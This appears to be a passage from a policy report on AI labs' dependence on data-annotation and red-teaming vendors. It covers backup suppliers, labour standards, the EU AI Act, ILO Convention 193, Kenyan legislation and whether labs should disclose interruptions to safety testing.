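A contract with an idle second vendor is little help in a failure, because the vendor has no trained team. If a lab instead gives the backup 20% of its orders and pays it 10% more for the same work, the total bill rises by 2%, and the lab can compare the two vendors' judgements all year. But if the main vendor fails, the backup has to grow fivefold to take over all the work. With an even split, it would only have to double, but the bill would rise by 5%.

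A second vendor is a bigger problem for secrecy, because it nearly doubles the chance of at least one leak. The lab can limit the damage by giving each vendor different confidential projects and comparing them on non-confidential items, but then neither vendor can take over the other's secret work without learning it from scratch. The lab's own platform, such as OpenAI's Feather, may be a better compromise, since annotators can work there without the vendor holding all the files.

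A second vendor also adds little reliability if it uses the same experts or software. The lab could ask a neutral firm to compare encrypted lists of the vendors' workers and report only the percentage of workers who appear on both. This would be better than forbidding people to work for two vendors, which would shrink the supply of experts and leave them with no income when a project paused. Nobody has published such a comparison, and workers might reasonably object to another company handling their personal data.

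NIST Special Publication 800-161, the US standards agency's guidance on software supply-chain security, recommends that organisations identify their critical suppliers, extend security requirements to subcontractors and plan for a supplier's failure. It is voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires it. A lab that followed it might have learned before the Mercor breach which vendors used LiteLLM, but probably couldn't have prevented the attack. The guidance covers cybersecurity, so a vendor that followed it could still lose its experienced annotators.

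### Voluntary standards for data work

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has the most useful purchasing guidance. *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources to Improve Conditions* lists its five guidelines, which include paying a living wage, running a pilot before the main project and verifying instructions. A longer draft, *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), turns them into questions for a lab to ask its vendors, such as how many workers quit and how many were dismissed in the past 12 months, and how often and why the vendor delays wages. The draft also recommends that labs warn vendors before requirements change, so that vendors have time to retrain people, and discuss changes in volume with them every month or quarter.

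A lab could learn a lot about fragility from good answers, even though the organisation wrote the questions to protect workers. But the list has no questions about a vendor's cash, its dependence on one customer or who would take over a safety test. Adoption is also uncertain. An AI developer quoted in Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line* complained that "there is no transparency in data labeling", and CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About* describes good corporate practice as "still nascent".

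Fairwork goes further by checking what companies do. Its standards cover full and timely pay and, for long-term projects, contracts that last at least as long as the project. It also offers certification to companies that make the standards binding in their supplier contracts. AI developers can apply, according to Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*.

Some evidence suggests that these reviews change vendors' policies. Fairwork (2025) reports that Appen scored 4 out of 10 and made 15 changes after its review, including more mental health support and better appeals procedures. It is unknown whether such changes keep experienced people in the job. Reviews are also too infrequent to warn a lab of a collapse. Fairwork schedules follow-up audits after one to two years, but Sama was issuing redundancy notices only six months after its latest review ended.

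### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on safety testing. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they obtained and selected their training and test data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. These developers must still test their models if a vendor disappears. But the Act doesn't require a backup supplier, and a vendor's collapse would not by itself count as a serious incident, which the Act defines by harms such as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure.

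Labour law is changing faster, though much of the change isn't in force. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The convention covers online work by employees and the self-employed, and deals with pay, suspension and termination, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

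The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) may not cover every annotation vendor. Its definition applies to companies that organise work through automated decision-making systems. That could well describe Mercor, but it fits less easily with a company like Sama, which has supervisors and offices. A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. This could raise vendors' costs in Europe while giving workers more security.

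The important proposal in Kenya is the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. According to the text in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), it would count people who work for an outsourcing company, on site or remotely, as employees. The company would be responsible for claims under their contracts and could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work. Fairwork said the bill could limit outsourcing companies' liability, but this text appears to do the opposite.

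The objection from workers' groups makes more sense if the bill protects the technology companies that hire vendors. Union leaders told Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, that the relevant clauses would shield multinational technology companies. If they are right, the bill would place the legal risk on the vendor, the company least able to bear it. A vendor like Sama could lose its main customer and then face the workers' claims alone, and workers who won would collect little if it had no money.

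In July 2026 the bill was still at its second reading in the National Assembly, and a judge had dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature. Kenya's government had also published a draft AI policy. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* describes its provisions, which include written contracts, reference rates for fair pay and duties for foreign companies that commission the work. If adopted, the policy would do more to involve the labs. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that a separate AI bill stalled in October when a Senate committee rejected it as too harsh on a young industry.

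None of these laws and standards requires a lab to keep human safety work going when a supplier fails. Better pay and longer contracts may indirectly make the supply more reliable by keeping experienced people, but a lab could comply with every law and standard and still depend on a single team of virologists.

### Should labs disclose their dependence?

Partnership on AI's *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* recommends transparency reports as one of five steps for AI developers. Such reports are mainly about how labs treat data workers. A report on fragility would need different facts, such as how many vendors supply each kind of safety work, what share the largest vendor has, and how long the lab would need to replace it.

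Labs have good reasons to object to publishing all this. A list of vendors would help hackers choose a target, and a sudden request for chemists might reveal what a lab was planning. A vendor that learned it was irreplaceable could raise its prices. Labs could easily avoid some of these problems by reporting shares in broad bands and leaving out names, much as Innodata does with its largest customer.

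Confidential reporting is probably better still. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess their dependence on any one of them and prepare plans for leaving the important ones. Regulators can see these registers, which aren't public. AI labs could give similar information to a regulator or to the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire. The cost should be modest for a lab that already knows whom it pays, although it would take some work to estimate honestly how long replacing each supplier would take.

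Serious interruptions are different because they affect what readers can conclude from a published safety test. If a lab loses half its red team three weeks before a release, it could say in the system card that it shortened the test, without naming the vendor. Adding that sentence takes almost no work and reveals no trade secrets. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra already includes a similar note about the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

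Deciding what counts as an interruption is harder. A lab could avoid reporting one by planning fewer human tests, or by changing the plan before the work began. An auditor would need to see the dated original plan to know whether anything was missing.
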